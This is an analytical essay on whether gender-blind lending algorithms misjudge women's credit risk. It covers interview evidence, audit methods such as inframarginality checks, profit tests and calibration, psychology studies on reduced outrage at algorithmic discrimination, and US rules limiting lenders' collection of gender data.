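Smith uses the term "encoded gender norms" for models that reproduce unexamined inequality, and it describes the problem with features well. If men own the house and hold the formal job, and a model raises scores for both, that social arrangement becomes part of the score without anyone intending it. To show this at a particular lender, a researcher would need to know which features lower women's scores. The researcher could then check whether women with those features repay as predicted, to distinguish inherited inequality from error.

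The term fits averaging less well because it suggests that the model has learned too much about gender, when a model that averages has learned too little. It applies to women a pattern that it learned mostly from men. This is close to Wajcman's point that designers treat men as the neutral case, but here the imbalance in the records is enough to cause the problem, even if no designer thought about men at all.

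Encoding also does not always show up as fewer loans for women. With a single cut-off, TymeBank's blind scores would have approved almost exactly the same share of women and men, and most of the bank's borrowers were women. Its approval rates would have shown no sign of inequality, even though the women it approved were safer borrowers than the men.

Smith advises close scrutiny of features that correlate with gender, and a cautious company might go further and delete them. Deleting a feature would help if it lowers women's scores for something that has no bearing on whether they repay. But a feature that correlates with gender may also be the only one that lets the model identify a woman as a safer borrower than a man with the same income. In the worked example, a lender that removed every such feature would go back to estimating 9% for everyone, and the 180 women who had got loans would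 lose them.

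## What women's better repayment does and does not prove

Smith's main sign that lending apps may discriminate is a mismatch between who gets loans and who repays them. Women's share of borrowers was lowest at two Indian lenders, at 20% to 30%, and highest in Mexico and the Philippines, at close to half. Their loans also tended to be smaller than men's. Yet interviewees said women everywhere were better at paying on time and avoiding default, whatever the loan size. A data scientist in California called women "just a much better bet if you are a bank". Smith sees this mismatch as a market inefficiency and a possible effect of discrimination.

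Her reasoning is appealing. If women repay better, a profit-seeking lender should keep approving more of them until the riskiest woman and the riskiest man it accepts are about equally risky. A lender that stops sooner turns away good customers.

All of this is hearsay, since no lender gave Smith its records. The Indian co-founder who said his company collects no information on gender also told her that 20% to 25% of its borrowers were women, so some of the figures may be estimates. But women probably do repay better. Caire and Fernandez Vidal have worked with more than a hundred lenders in developing markets and have seen very few where men were more likely to pay on time.

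### Where the gap opens

Before a woman appears in a lender's records as a borrower, she needs a phone that can run the app, she has to apply, and the lender has to approve her. The lender then offers an amount, and she decides how much of it to take. Women can fall behind at any of these stages, but the scoring model determines only approval and the amount offered.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What would reveal a gap |
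|---|---|---|
| Access to a phone | Income, handset prices, family customs | Surveys of the whole population |
| Application | The customer, influenced by the lender's marketing | The gender of applicants |
| Approval | The model and the lender's cut-off | Approvals of women and men with the same actual risk |
| Amount offered | The model and the lender's limits | Offers to women and men with the same actual risk |
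| Amount taken | The customer, up to the limit offered | The amounts offered and borrowed |

Phones account for part of the gap. According to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), women in low- and middle-income countries were 7% less likely than men to own a mobile phone in 2025, 13% less likely to own a smartphone and 12% less likely to use the internet on a phone. The gap in mobile internet use was 25% in South Asia and 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa, but only 4% in East Asia and the Pacific and 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The regions with wide gaps are also the ones where Smith's lenders reported few female borrowers.

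If a population has equal numbers of men and women, a 25% gap means 75 women are online for every 100 men. Women would then be 75/175, or 43%, of the people who could use a lending app, well above the 20% to 30% that the Indian lenders reported. However, Smith cites an older GSMA gap of 52% for India, which would make women 32% of potential users. Her interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024, when the gap was probably between the two. If phones were the main obstacle, women's share of borrowers at Indian lenders should have risen as the gap narrowed, and the lenders could check whether it did.

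Even the number of women without phones is uncertain. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses World Bank surveys of about 1,000 adults in each of 141 economies. It reports that women in low- and middle-income economies are 9 percentage points less likely than men to own a phone, and that more than 300 million women in South Asia alone don't have one. GSMA, which surveyed people in 14 countries and modelled the rest, estimates 160 million for South Asia. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, phone access explains more of the gap in borrowing.

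Access to bank accounts has become a weaker explanation. The World Bank's *The power of payments* reports a gender gap in account ownership of 5 percentage points across low- and middle-income countries, less than half the gap a decade earlier. In India, women and men are equally likely to have an account, according to CGAP's *Access to Agency*, but 18% of women's accounts are inactive, compared with 11% of men's. Access to mobile money is less equal. GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* found that women were 36% less likely than men to have a mobile-money account in 2024. In a country like Kenya, a woman without such an account also has no mobile-money history for a lender to score.

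Fewer women also seem to apply. An executive in India told Smith that men generally apply for a family's loans. Smith also cites a review of three studies of digital lenders, in which the people seeking loans were disproportionately men. According to the IFC, women are less likely than men to apply for credit and more likely to be refused, and they tend to get smaller amounts or worse terms.

It is hard to tell from women's share of borrowers alone whether women apply less often or are approved less often. GSMA's figures imply that of 1,000 South Asian women and 1,000 South Asian men, about 510 women and 680 men use the internet on a phone. If 10% of these women and 20% of these men apply for a loan, and the lender approves half the applicants from each group, women will be 27% of its borrowers. Women will also be 27% of borrowers if both groups apply at the same rate but the lender approves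 men at twice the rate of women.

Loan sizes are just as ambiguous. If the trader in Nairobi borrows $20, she may have wanted only $20, or she may have asked for $60 and accepted what the app offered.

### Why safer borrowers don't prove a higher bar

Women's better repayment seems to show that lenders' decisions are biased against them. In CGAP's guide, Caire and Fernandez Vidal argue that if a lender judges women's and men's risk equally accurately, the women and men it approves should be equally risky. Since the approved women repay better, the two authors conclude that women have had to meet a stricter standard.

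The first step of this argument is wrong, because women can repay better than men even when both face the same cut-off. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk of default exactly and approves anyone whose risk is below 10%. Half of the women who apply have a 2% risk and half have a 6% risk. Half of the men have a 4% risk and half have a 9% risk. The lender approves all of them, and on average 4% of the women and 6.5% of the men default.

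Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. The cut-off affects only borderline applicants, but the average default rate depends on everyone below the cut-off. If one group has more people far below it, that group's average default rate will be lower even when the lender treats both groups identically.

Average default rates can also hide a stricter standard for women. Suppose another lender approves men whose risk of default is below 10%, but women only if their risk is below 7%. Half of its male applicants have a 2% risk and half have a 9% risk, while half of its female applicants have a 6% risk and half have an 8% risk. It approves all the men, who default at an average rate of 5.5%, and only the safer women, who default at a rate of 6%. Because the approved women repay slightly worse than the men, a critic who looked only at averages would find no sign of discrimination against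 women, even though the lender refuses women with an 8% risk and accepts men with a 9% risk.

One of the invented examples in CGAP's guide has this problem. A lender scores its borrowers from 0 to 100 and wants no more than about 4% of its loans to go bad. The guide suggests treating women and men as separate portfolios and holding each to that same average, which would let the lender approve women who score above 20 and men who score above 60. The lender would then approve women scoring 21 to 30, even though 8% of their loans go bad, and refuse men scoring 51 to 60, even though only 6% of theirs do.

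The separate cut-offs that the guide tried on TymeBank's records also aimed at equal averages, so they may have overcorrected in the same way. After AB Bank Zambia gave women extra points, women and men had equal rates of bad loans, but this doesn't prove that the bank then held them to the same standard.

Women's better repayment could also result from differences in who applies. Smith cites research suggesting that women are less willing than men to take financial risks. If many women apply only when they are sure they can repay, while men apply more freely, the women who borrow will be safer borrowers on average. This would explain the mismatch Smith describes between the small number of female borrowers and their good repayment, even if the model made no mistake.

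Smith's explanation could still be right for some or all of these lenders. A model that overstates women's risk would also produce fewer female borrowers and better repayment among them. The mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but telling the explanations apart requires other evidence.

### Tests that look past the average

One test looks at borrowers who only just got a loan. If the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 10%, an auditor can compare women and men with estimates between 9% and 10%. About 9.5% of each group should default. If 9.5% of the men do but only 6% of the women, the lender is probably turning away women just beyond the cut-off who are safer than some of the men it accepts. The auditor would need roughly 500 women and 500 men in this range to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't chance. A lender with millions of users could find that many,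 but a small start-up might not.

This test has to compare repayment. In *Check Your Bias!*, a field guide for lenders, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly (2022) suggest a related comparison of how often women and men just above and below the cut-off get loans. It is useful where staff can overrule the score, because it may show that they make more exceptions for men. But a fully automated, gender-blind lender gives everyone with the same score the same decision, so it would pass that comparison even if every woman's score were wrong.

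The same is true of experiments that change only the applicant's gender. Caire and Fernandez Vidal cite one by Montoya and colleagues (2020), in which women's loan requests were approved 18.3% less often than otherwise identical requests from men. This is strong evidence of discrimination when people make the decisions. But a model that doesn't use gender as an input would treat the paired requests alike, even if its predictions about women in general were badly wrong.

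An auditor can also test calibration by comparing women and men with the same score across the whole range. TymeBank's five risk bands allow such a comparison, and women's loans went bad less often than men's in every band except the safest. The rates were 3.3% for women and 5.1% for men in the second-safest band, and 11.9% and 13.0% in the riskiest. This is better evidence than women's lower overall rate, because the people in each band looked about equally risky to the bank. The evidence is imperfect because women might cluster at the safer end of each band, but narrower bands would reduce that problem.

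The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at profit instead. If a lender charges each borrower according to her risk, it should expect about the same return from everyone. A group that brings in higher returns has probably paid too much for its risk.

Suppose the first lender, the one with a single 10% cut-off, wants a 5% return on every loan and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. It needs to charge a fee of 7.1% to someone with a 2% risk, 9.4% at a 4% risk, 11.7% at 6% and 15.4% at 9%. The women still default less than the men, but the lender earns 5% from both groups, so anyone comparing returns would not be misled by the difference in default rates. If the lender mistook the women with a 6% risk for people with a 9% risk, it would charge them 15.4% and earn about 8.5%, and that higher return would reveal the mistake.

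Becker's test works less well if everyone pays the same price. If all these borrowers paid $3 on a $20 loan, the lender would earn 10.4% on the women's loans and 7.5% on the men's because the women are safer. One might object to charging safe and risky borrowers the same fee, but the difference in returns wouldn't show that women had to meet a stricter standard to get a loan. An auditor of a phone-based lender would therefore need to know how it sets prices before drawing conclusions from its profits.

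### An audit of 79,251 American loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to an American platform that does vary its prices with risk. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, averaging about $9,400. Software alone made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers had the borrowers' monthly repayments and all the variables in the platform's risk model, which outside auditors rarely get.

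They measured profit by the annual internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. The platform earned 9.1% on women's loans and 8.3% on men's, a difference of about $80 a year on every $10,000 outstanding. Women and men paid almost the same average interest rate, 19.6% and 19.7%, but 10.5% of women defaulted, compared with 11.8% of men.

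Caution about risk can't explain why the platform earned higher returns from women than from men. A lender may legitimately want a higher expected return on riskier loans to make up for the uncertainty, and this platform did set higher target returns for riskier borrowers. But its average target was lower for women than for men, and it lost a smaller share of the money it lent to women. Under its own plan, it should have earned slightly more from men.

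Men may also shop around more and accept only good offers, which would leave the lender with less profitable male customers. To test this, the researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they asked for. Men's loans would still have brought in less than women's. This check is weaker than the first because most of these loans were never made, so the researchers had to predict the profits using a formula based on people who did borrow.

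The best explanation Coots and colleagues found was that the model overstated women's risk. The platform wouldn't share its risk scores, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, leaving out gender and race. Its predictions were about right for men but slightly too high for women, as can happen when a blind model averages over groups that differ. They also checked the platform's actual decisions, using interest rates as a stand-in for the hidden scores because the platform charged more to people it considered riskier. Among borrowers paying the same rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men. The comparison at equal scores therefore agrees with the profit test.

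The researchers then trained a model that used gender and race, and its predictions matched actual default rates for both women and men. They estimated that using it would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points and lower men's by about 0.5. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points, while women's would stay about the same. These figures don't isolate the effect of gender, because the new model also added race.

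Adding gender and race barely changed the model's overall accuracy. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the blind model rated the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, and the aware model did so 66.7% of the time. An engineer who looked only at this measure would see almost no reason to choose the aware model, and might never learn that the blind model was overcharging women.

The researchers also had to rely on guesses about who was a woman, because American lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their gender. The platform estimated gender from first names and couldn't do so for 17% of the borrowers. Wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured gap, because they put some men's loans among the women's and vice versa. If 5% of the labels were wrong in each direction, a true gap of 0.9 points would appear as about 0.8. The real gap in returns could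 therefore be somewhat larger than the measured one, provided the wrong guesses were roughly random.

The model made the opposite mistake with Black borrowers by underestimating their risk. The platform earned 7.7% on their loans, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The model that used race and gender would lower Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. So leaving a characteristic out of a model doesn't always hurt the disadvantaged group. Anyone who uses this audit to argue that the platform overcharged women also has to accept its finding that the platform undercharged Black borrowers for their risk.

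The profit test would also miss some kinds of discrimination. If the platform had refused half of all women at random and charged the rest fair prices, its returns on women's and men's loans would have been equal. The test does not show why a group paid too much, either. The Chinese platform that charged women more because they put up with higher prices would have failed it even with perfect risk estimates. Coots and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they count that kind of pricing as discrimination too.

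Coots and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other lenders, and cite a 2025 study by Liu and Liang in which credit scores also overstated women's default risk among American subprime borrowers, people with poor credit records. But a three-year loan of $9,400 is very different from a $20 loan in Nairobi, and the error could go in the other direction there.

### Audits that found little or no gap

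Women's World Banking, a nonprofit that works to bring more women into the financial system, began auditing lenders for bias in 2021. It worked with researchers in Zurich and three partner lenders: Lendingkart in India, Aflore in Colombia and a Mexican bank identified as Banco Anonimo. Data.org, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the work, according to the University of Zurich. Mirpourian and colleagues write that they had expected some bias in nearly any set of loans and were surprised to find all three lenders "mostly fair".

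Lendingkart makes mostly unsecured loans to small businesses. Kelly (2022), in *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart*, reports that women were about as likely as men to get a loan and received similar scores, and that gender had almost no effect on the size or price of their loans. Women and men also repaid equally well, whereas in the Indian market as a whole, 7% of men's loans and 4% of women's were in serious arrears. The slight imbalance that remained at Lendingkart came from the small number of women who applied.

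Equal repayment rates alone wouldn't show that Lendingkart held women and men to the same standard, just as unequal rates don't prove that a lender used different standards. But similar scores and similar repayment together are fairly good evidence that the model wasn't overstating women's risk on average. Kelly, who was Women's World Banking's director of research and advocacy, says Lendingkart became fair by trying to be accurate. That may be true of Lendingkart, but it isn't a general rule, because the American platform's variables produced a model that predicted men's defaults well and women's less well.

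The audit also addressed a narrower question than Smith does. It controlled for other characteristics and compared a hypothetical woman with a similar man. Mirpourian and colleagues accept income as a control and consider it justifiable to score people on income even where women earn less. Such an audit can show that a lender treats women and men with the same income alike, but it doesn't address the complaint that women get less credit because they have lower incomes.

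The project's funder, data.org, gives a less flattering summary in *Women's World Banking*. It reports that the audits in all three countries found some women whom the lenders had refused but should have approved, and warns that lenders with few women in their records were at high risk of future bias. These findings don't necessarily contradict Kelly's. Any imperfect model refuses some good applicants of both sexes, so the important question is whether it wrongly refuses women more often than men.

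The auditors had no repayment records for refused applicants, so they estimated how those applicants would have repaid. One of their methods matches each refused applicant with approved applicants who have similar characteristics and assumes that she would have repaid as they did. This method needs no new loans, but it can't show whether refused women would have repaid differently from similar approved borrowers. Approving some applicants at random would give a more trustworthy answer.

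Inframarginality can affect this kind of audit too. Lenders using the scorecard from Mirpourian and colleagues check whether refused women have higher average scores than refused men. In the sample answers, refused women average 350 and refused men 300, and the imaginary bank loses a point. But if the bank refuses everyone below 400, this difference can arise without any unfairness if more of the refused women happened to score close to the cut-off. *Making Data Work for Women*, data.org's earlier account of the project, similarly treats women's higher rejection rate as a problem because their average credit score is the same as men's. Suppose two women both score 600, and two men score 500 and 700. The averages are equal, but a lender with a cut-off of 650 will approve one man and neither woman.

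These three audits are still useful evidence against assuming that every lending model penalises women, particularly since the people who ran them expected to find bias. But lenders who let outsiders examine their loans may be more careful than those who don't, so the results are weak evidence about the companies in Smith's study, none of which gave her its loan data.

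## Why belief in objectivity leads to less checking

Few of the companies in Smith's study seem to have checked how their models perform for women and men separately. All but one insisted they were fair, but only the California manager, with her equal loss ratio, explicitly described a way of measuring fairness. A few other interviewees said they tracked loss ratios. The rest gave no sign that anyone had tested their models on different groups, though they may not have mentioned every test.

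When Smith asked what share of borrowers were women, more than half of her interviewees gave rough figures, and several others didn't know or wouldn't say. An employee of an Indian lender could estimate the share, but he said that his company generally hadn't looked into differences between women and men and that nobody had ever brought the subject up. The head of another company said it had no time to track its effects on customers at all, let alone separately for women and men.

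### Fairness by declaration

Smith calls this pattern fairness by declaration. A company declares itself fair because it uses machine learning, or because it lends to people whom banks neglect, and it does this instead of testing whether its lending is fair. She doesn't think these companies are lying. If they believe that their method is inherently fair, measuring fairness seems pointless to them.

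A rough calculation shows how belief in objectivity could reduce checking without anyone being careless. Suppose an audit by gender costs $10,000 in staff time, and correcting a serious error would be worth $200,000 to the lender, mostly from good customers it now turns away. A manager who thinks the chance of such an error is 2% expects the audit to bring in $4,000, which is less than it costs, and skips it. One who thinks the chance is 20% expects $40,000 and orders the audit. Both decisions are sensible given what the managers believe, but only the second manager will learn whether the belief was right. The first will see total defaults match the prediction, but that total can't show an error specific to women, so next year's estimate will still be 2%.

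By the same calculation, a missing audit is weak evidence of what a manager believes. A manager who strongly suspects an error might still skip the audit because the company is short of data scientists, which makes an audit harder, or because it doesn't consider inequality its job to fix, which makes the result less valuable to it. One of Smith's interviewees, a chief technology officer in California, said he would love a formula that produced a number and let him call the tool fair, but that he first needed to find out what fairness was, so his problem was not overconfidence.

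An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show half of a group of managers the audit by Coots and colleagues, in which a gender-blind model overstated women's risk, and then compare how many managers in each half order an audit of their own. The information would raise their estimate of the chance of an error without making an audit cheaper. If both halves ordered audits at the same rate, cost or indifference would be a better explanation than belief in machine objectivity.

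Smith's interviews also suggest that a lack of contrary evidence is only part of the problem. The man who said his company didn't know its customers' gender also told Smith, "If you are a woman, you are a better repayer than a man." Perhaps some record at his company does show gender, or he was repeating what people in the industry say. Either way, he had a reason to ask whether the model was underrating women, but he treated their better repayment as just a fact about women.

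### Less anger at an algorithm than at a person

Angry customers or journalists could force a company to check something its managers take for granted. But *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people are less angry about discrimination when software is responsible. The paper reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. More than 3,900 people took part, and about 3,570 remained after the researchers dropped those who failed attention checks.

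In the typical story, a technology company gets many applications from women but hires almost none. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where women get lower ratings than men. Some participants read that a self-learning algorithm rated the applicants, and others read that a human resources specialist did. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows below come from three of the studies.

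| What participants rated | Algorithm | Person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity of the rater | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Prejudiced motive of the rater | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Their own outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. With a *d* of 0.42, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the human specialist would be more outraged about 62% of the time. The difference is noticeable, but the groups overlap a great deal, and people who read about the algorithm were still fairly angry.

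The first 240 participants showed no clear difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more than 500 others. Enlarging a sample after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension beforehand and the final difference was far too large to put down to chance. Five further experiments on gender, race and age found the same effect, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest came from the most representative sample, 1,503 people in Britain, where the effect was clearer among men than among women.

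The liability result is narrow because only men took part, and they read that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent. People who think software has no motives will find less intent. We can't infer from this result how they would judge a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't depend on intent.

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates because they see less prejudice behind its decision. If they are right, a company should also get less praise when its algorithm does good, and it did. When the screening favored women and the company hired more of them than its rivals, positive ratings of the company averaged 42 if an algorithm was responsible and 51 if a person was. When the screening worked against women, negative ratings averaged 54 for an algorithm and 60 for a person. So a lender's reputation may suffer less when its software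 treats women badly than when a prejudiced loan officer does, and it may gain less when the software treats them well than when a loan officer does. In both cases, concern for its reputation gives the lender less reason to check how its software treats women.

People's outrage at discrimination by an algorithm depended on who had programmed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 when a person discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did and the story didn't describe its programmers. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company that was run by men, had a workforce that was 95% male, paid women less and had a reputation for hostility to them. It fell to 4.96 when women ran the company and it paid everyone equally. The discrimination was identical in all four stories. Smith's lenders aim to help people whom banks ignore, so they might get an especially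 mild reaction if their models turned out to harm women.

That experiment may partly have measured anger at a sexist employer. Another study didn't mention programmers and instead tried to change the perceived motive by describing the algorithm as humanlike. People then rated its prejudice at 60 out of 100 instead of 46, but their outrage stayed at about 52. The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of a humanlike machine, which may have cancelled the effect. Their explanation is plausible, but the result makes the link between motive and anger less certain.

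### Technology workers in Norway

The participants most like Smith's interviewees were 155 employees, after exclusions, of five Norwegian companies that supply technology to banks and other financial firms. They imagined that their company had given control of hiring to either a computer program or a man called Mr. Davie, and that the program or Mr. Davie then marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". Their outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for Mr. Davie, an effect size of 0.34.

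Knowing about AI did not make people judge the program more harshly. Employees who considered themselves unusually knowledgeable showed the largest difference, and those who rated their knowledge well below average showed none. Bigman and colleagues couldn't tell why. Experts may be more inclined to blame the training data, which would be reasonable but might also make the discrimination feel like nobody's fault.

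The same employees also said how far they thought the company should apologize, run an internal audit and try to hire more women. Their answers did not differ clearly between the program and Mr. Davie, though a sample of 155 could easily miss a modest difference. Still, this is the closest any of the eight studies came to measuring support for checking, and it gives no sign that less angry people want fewer audits.

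Participants in all eight studies also learned of the discrimination from the story they were given. A lender's customers and staff usually don't have this information, and the paradox is about whether anyone looks for it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how little pressure a company would face once discrimination was found than of why nobody finds it.

### When an unequal result looks deserved

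In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) studied how people interpret decisions with unequal outcomes. Participants, even those from stigmatized groups, were less inclined to suspect bias when an algorithm made the decisions, because they expected it to treat everyone equally. Being less suspicious made them less willing to act against possibly discriminatory outcomes and more willing to endorse stereotypes.

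Suppose a lending app approves 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. If loan officers had made those decisions, an observer might wonder whether they were biased. An observer who is sure the app is impartial will look for another explanation and may conclude that women are worse borrowers. That observer would then see no reason to audit the app, even though the gap ought to prompt an audit.

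The effect on stereotypes may not hold in every case. In one of their studies, Bigman and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that men are statistically better at math than women. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100, both when an algorithm had discriminated and when a person had.

Applicants may also be less likely to complain when a machine gives them bad news. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments on workplace decisions with 2,794 participants. People thought an unfavorable decision was fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a human. They also reacted to it less negatively, apparently because they thought of AI as unemotional. If the trader in Nairobi feels the same way about a refused loan, she may accept it without complaint, and the lender will miss a warning that its model is wrong.

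*Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) points out that women often experience discrimination from human decision-makers and may turn to algorithms hoping for a neutral judgment. A woman who has met prejudiced loan officers has good reason to prefer an app, but she can't tell from that experience whether the app's scores are accurate for women.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people about algorithmic bias makes them more suspicious. In Choi and Chao's last experiment, reminding people that AI can be biased narrowed the gap between how fair they considered AI and how fair they considered a human. But in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), a hiring experiment with 716 participants, explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change people's views. The general point that algorithms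 can inherit bias may be too abstract to change how people judge a particular decision.

People may be more likely to question an algorithm when they notice its bias. In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants who noticed that an algorithm was biased rated algorithms as less fair, although people who already distrusted algorithms may have been more likely to notice. Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of protected groups respond more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as humans do, for instance by using proxies. A lender that advertises its app as blind to gender makes it harder for women to see the app as sorting people this way, even if its model has inferred gender from their phone data.

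### People who think they are objective

Two older studies, neither involving algorithms, looked at confidence in one's own impartiality or in an employer's. In *I think it, therefore it's true*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2007) had participants judge a male or female candidate for a stereotypically male job. Some participants first answered questions designed to make them feel objective. Feeling objective increased discrimination against the woman, particularly among people who already held stereotypes or had just been made to think of them. Uhlmann and Cohen suggest that people who feel objective treat whatever comes to mind as sound and act on it.

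In three experiments reported in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010), 445 people with managerial experience read employee profiles and recommended bonuses. When the company's stated values emphasized rewarding merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman, so the company's claim to be fair seems to have made their decisions less fair.

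The findings closely resemble Smith's fairness by declaration, but they are indirect evidence for it because the studies measured how people treated women, not whether anyone checked the results. Uhlmann and Cohen also relied partly on priming, in which a brief task is supposed to change later behavior, and many priming effects from that period have disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Castilla and Benard's participants judged each employee individually, whereas a scoring model applies one rule to everyone. Personal confidence could still matter when a lender's staff choose the target or trim the list of features, since an engineer who feels objective may see no need to question a hunch about who repays.

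### How far this carries over to lending

People don't always give algorithms the benefit of the doubt. In one of the hiring studies by Bigman and colleagues, participants rated their outrage at a company before and after learning that its résumé screening had worked against women. Beforehand, outrage averaged 24 out of 100 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a person. Afterward, the averages were 64.5 and 60, too close to show a clear difference. The discrimination raised outrage by about 41 points when an algorithm was responsible, compared with 49 for a person, but the company didn't end up in a better position because its use of an algorithm had already annoyed people.

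Bank customers may feel a similar dislike. Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that customers generally preferred a human loan officer, whom they considered more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted algorithms more readily when they could understand how the decision was made. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, ran an experiment on loan decisions in which some participants were ready to punish a bank over its use of an algorithm. Public anger can also lead to scrutiny, as it did when customers alleged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits.

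A person can dislike algorithms for being cold and inflexible and still believe they are impartial. After being refused a loan, that person might ask to speak to a human, but wouldn't necessarily ask how many women the lender had refused.

The main idea in the hiring experiments, that software has no prejudiced motives, is about machines, not jobs, so it probably applies to loans too, though the effects may differ in size. Applicants might find it more natural for a lender than an employer to rely on numbers, which could increase their trust. They might also be angrier about a loan they urgently need. The participants in Bigman and colleagues' studies lived in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, and people in Kenya or India who have used lending apps could react differently.

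A lending experiment suggests that people do care about errors that hurt women once they see the numbers. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 594 Americans to choose between two loan algorithms. One ignored gender and judged about 90% of applicants correctly, but it wrongly refused qualified women more often than qualified men. The other wrongly refused qualified women and men at equal rates but was less accurate overall. In the most unequal version, the gender-blind algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women.

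The estimated chance that a participant would choose the more equal algorithm was 29% when the gap was 4 percentage points, 50% when it was 10, and 73% when it was 20. Participants also cared about accuracy, and the chance fell from 83% when the more equal algorithm was 2 points less accurate to 15% when it was 15 points less accurate. They could weigh the gap against accuracy because the researchers gave them error rates for women and men. Borrowers from the companies in Smith's study don't have such figures, and many of the companies probably don't either.

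There is also some evidence from real lending that questioning a machine's advice improves decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers who were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, rather than accept them automatically, made more accurate and fairer decisions. These officers could look again at an individual applicant, but an averaging error like the one Coots and colleagues found would be much harder for them to spot because it shows up only across many borrowers.

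## How the law blocks or requires checks on lending models

A woman can't tell from her own case that an averaging error has made her score too low. To find the error and have it corrected, an outsider needs data on which borrowers are women, access to the model or its results, and a law that covers neutral-looking rules.

A country can provide two of these and still leave the error uncorrected. Suppose a regulator could demand every score and repayment record from the Nairobi trader's lender. If the lender had never recorded gender, the regulator couldn't separate the women's records from the men's. If it had, but the law covered only deliberate discrimination, the regulator could prove that the model overstated women's risk but couldn't make the lender fix it.

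### Whether a lender may ask

American law requires mortgage lenders to ask about an applicant's sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, but Regulation B forbids the question for most other personal borrowing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is now responsible for the regulation, publishes the wording in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. An application form may offer titles such as Ms. or Mr. if it says that choosing one is optional. A lender may also ask about sex for a self-test, a voluntary check of its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It must then tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it can't legally discriminate on the basis of their answer.

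To encourage self-tests, the regulation generally prevents government agencies and applicants from using the results against the lender in a case under the Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets many limits on this protection. It covers only tests that create new information, so a statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify. A lender that guessed gender from the first names in its files, probably the cheapest way to check a model, would have no protection under this rule, though it might be able to claim attorney-client privilege. A lender also loses the protection if it publishes the results, even to show that its lending is fair. If the test shows a probable violation, the lender keeps the protection only if it corrects the problem.

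The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original ban, proposed relaxing it in 1999 by letting lenders collect data on sex and race voluntarily. It received more than 600 comments and dropped the idea in 2003. *Fair Lending* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined that decision. The Federal Reserve feared that some lenders would use the data to discriminate, and that the data would be unreliable because each lender would collect them differently. Critics replied that a loan officer who meets an applicant can usually see that she is a woman, so writing it down adds little risk.

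Many of these critics still agreed that voluntary collection would achieve little. Few lenders would volunteer, because the data could lead to regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits. Those that did would tend to have good compliance programs, so the figures would make lending look fairer than it was. Meanwhile, examiners checking loans other than mortgages sometimes had to guess from first names which applicants were women.

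In 2009 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring lenders to report more data, including the sex of people who apply for nonmortgage loans. Congress expanded mortgage reporting the next year and ordered lenders to report on small-business loans, but left out ordinary personal loans. The CFPB cut back the small-business requirement in May 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version excludes small-dollar transactions and no longer requires lenders to report prices or reasons for denial. The remaining data can show whether women are refused more often, but little about why or about what approved women pay.

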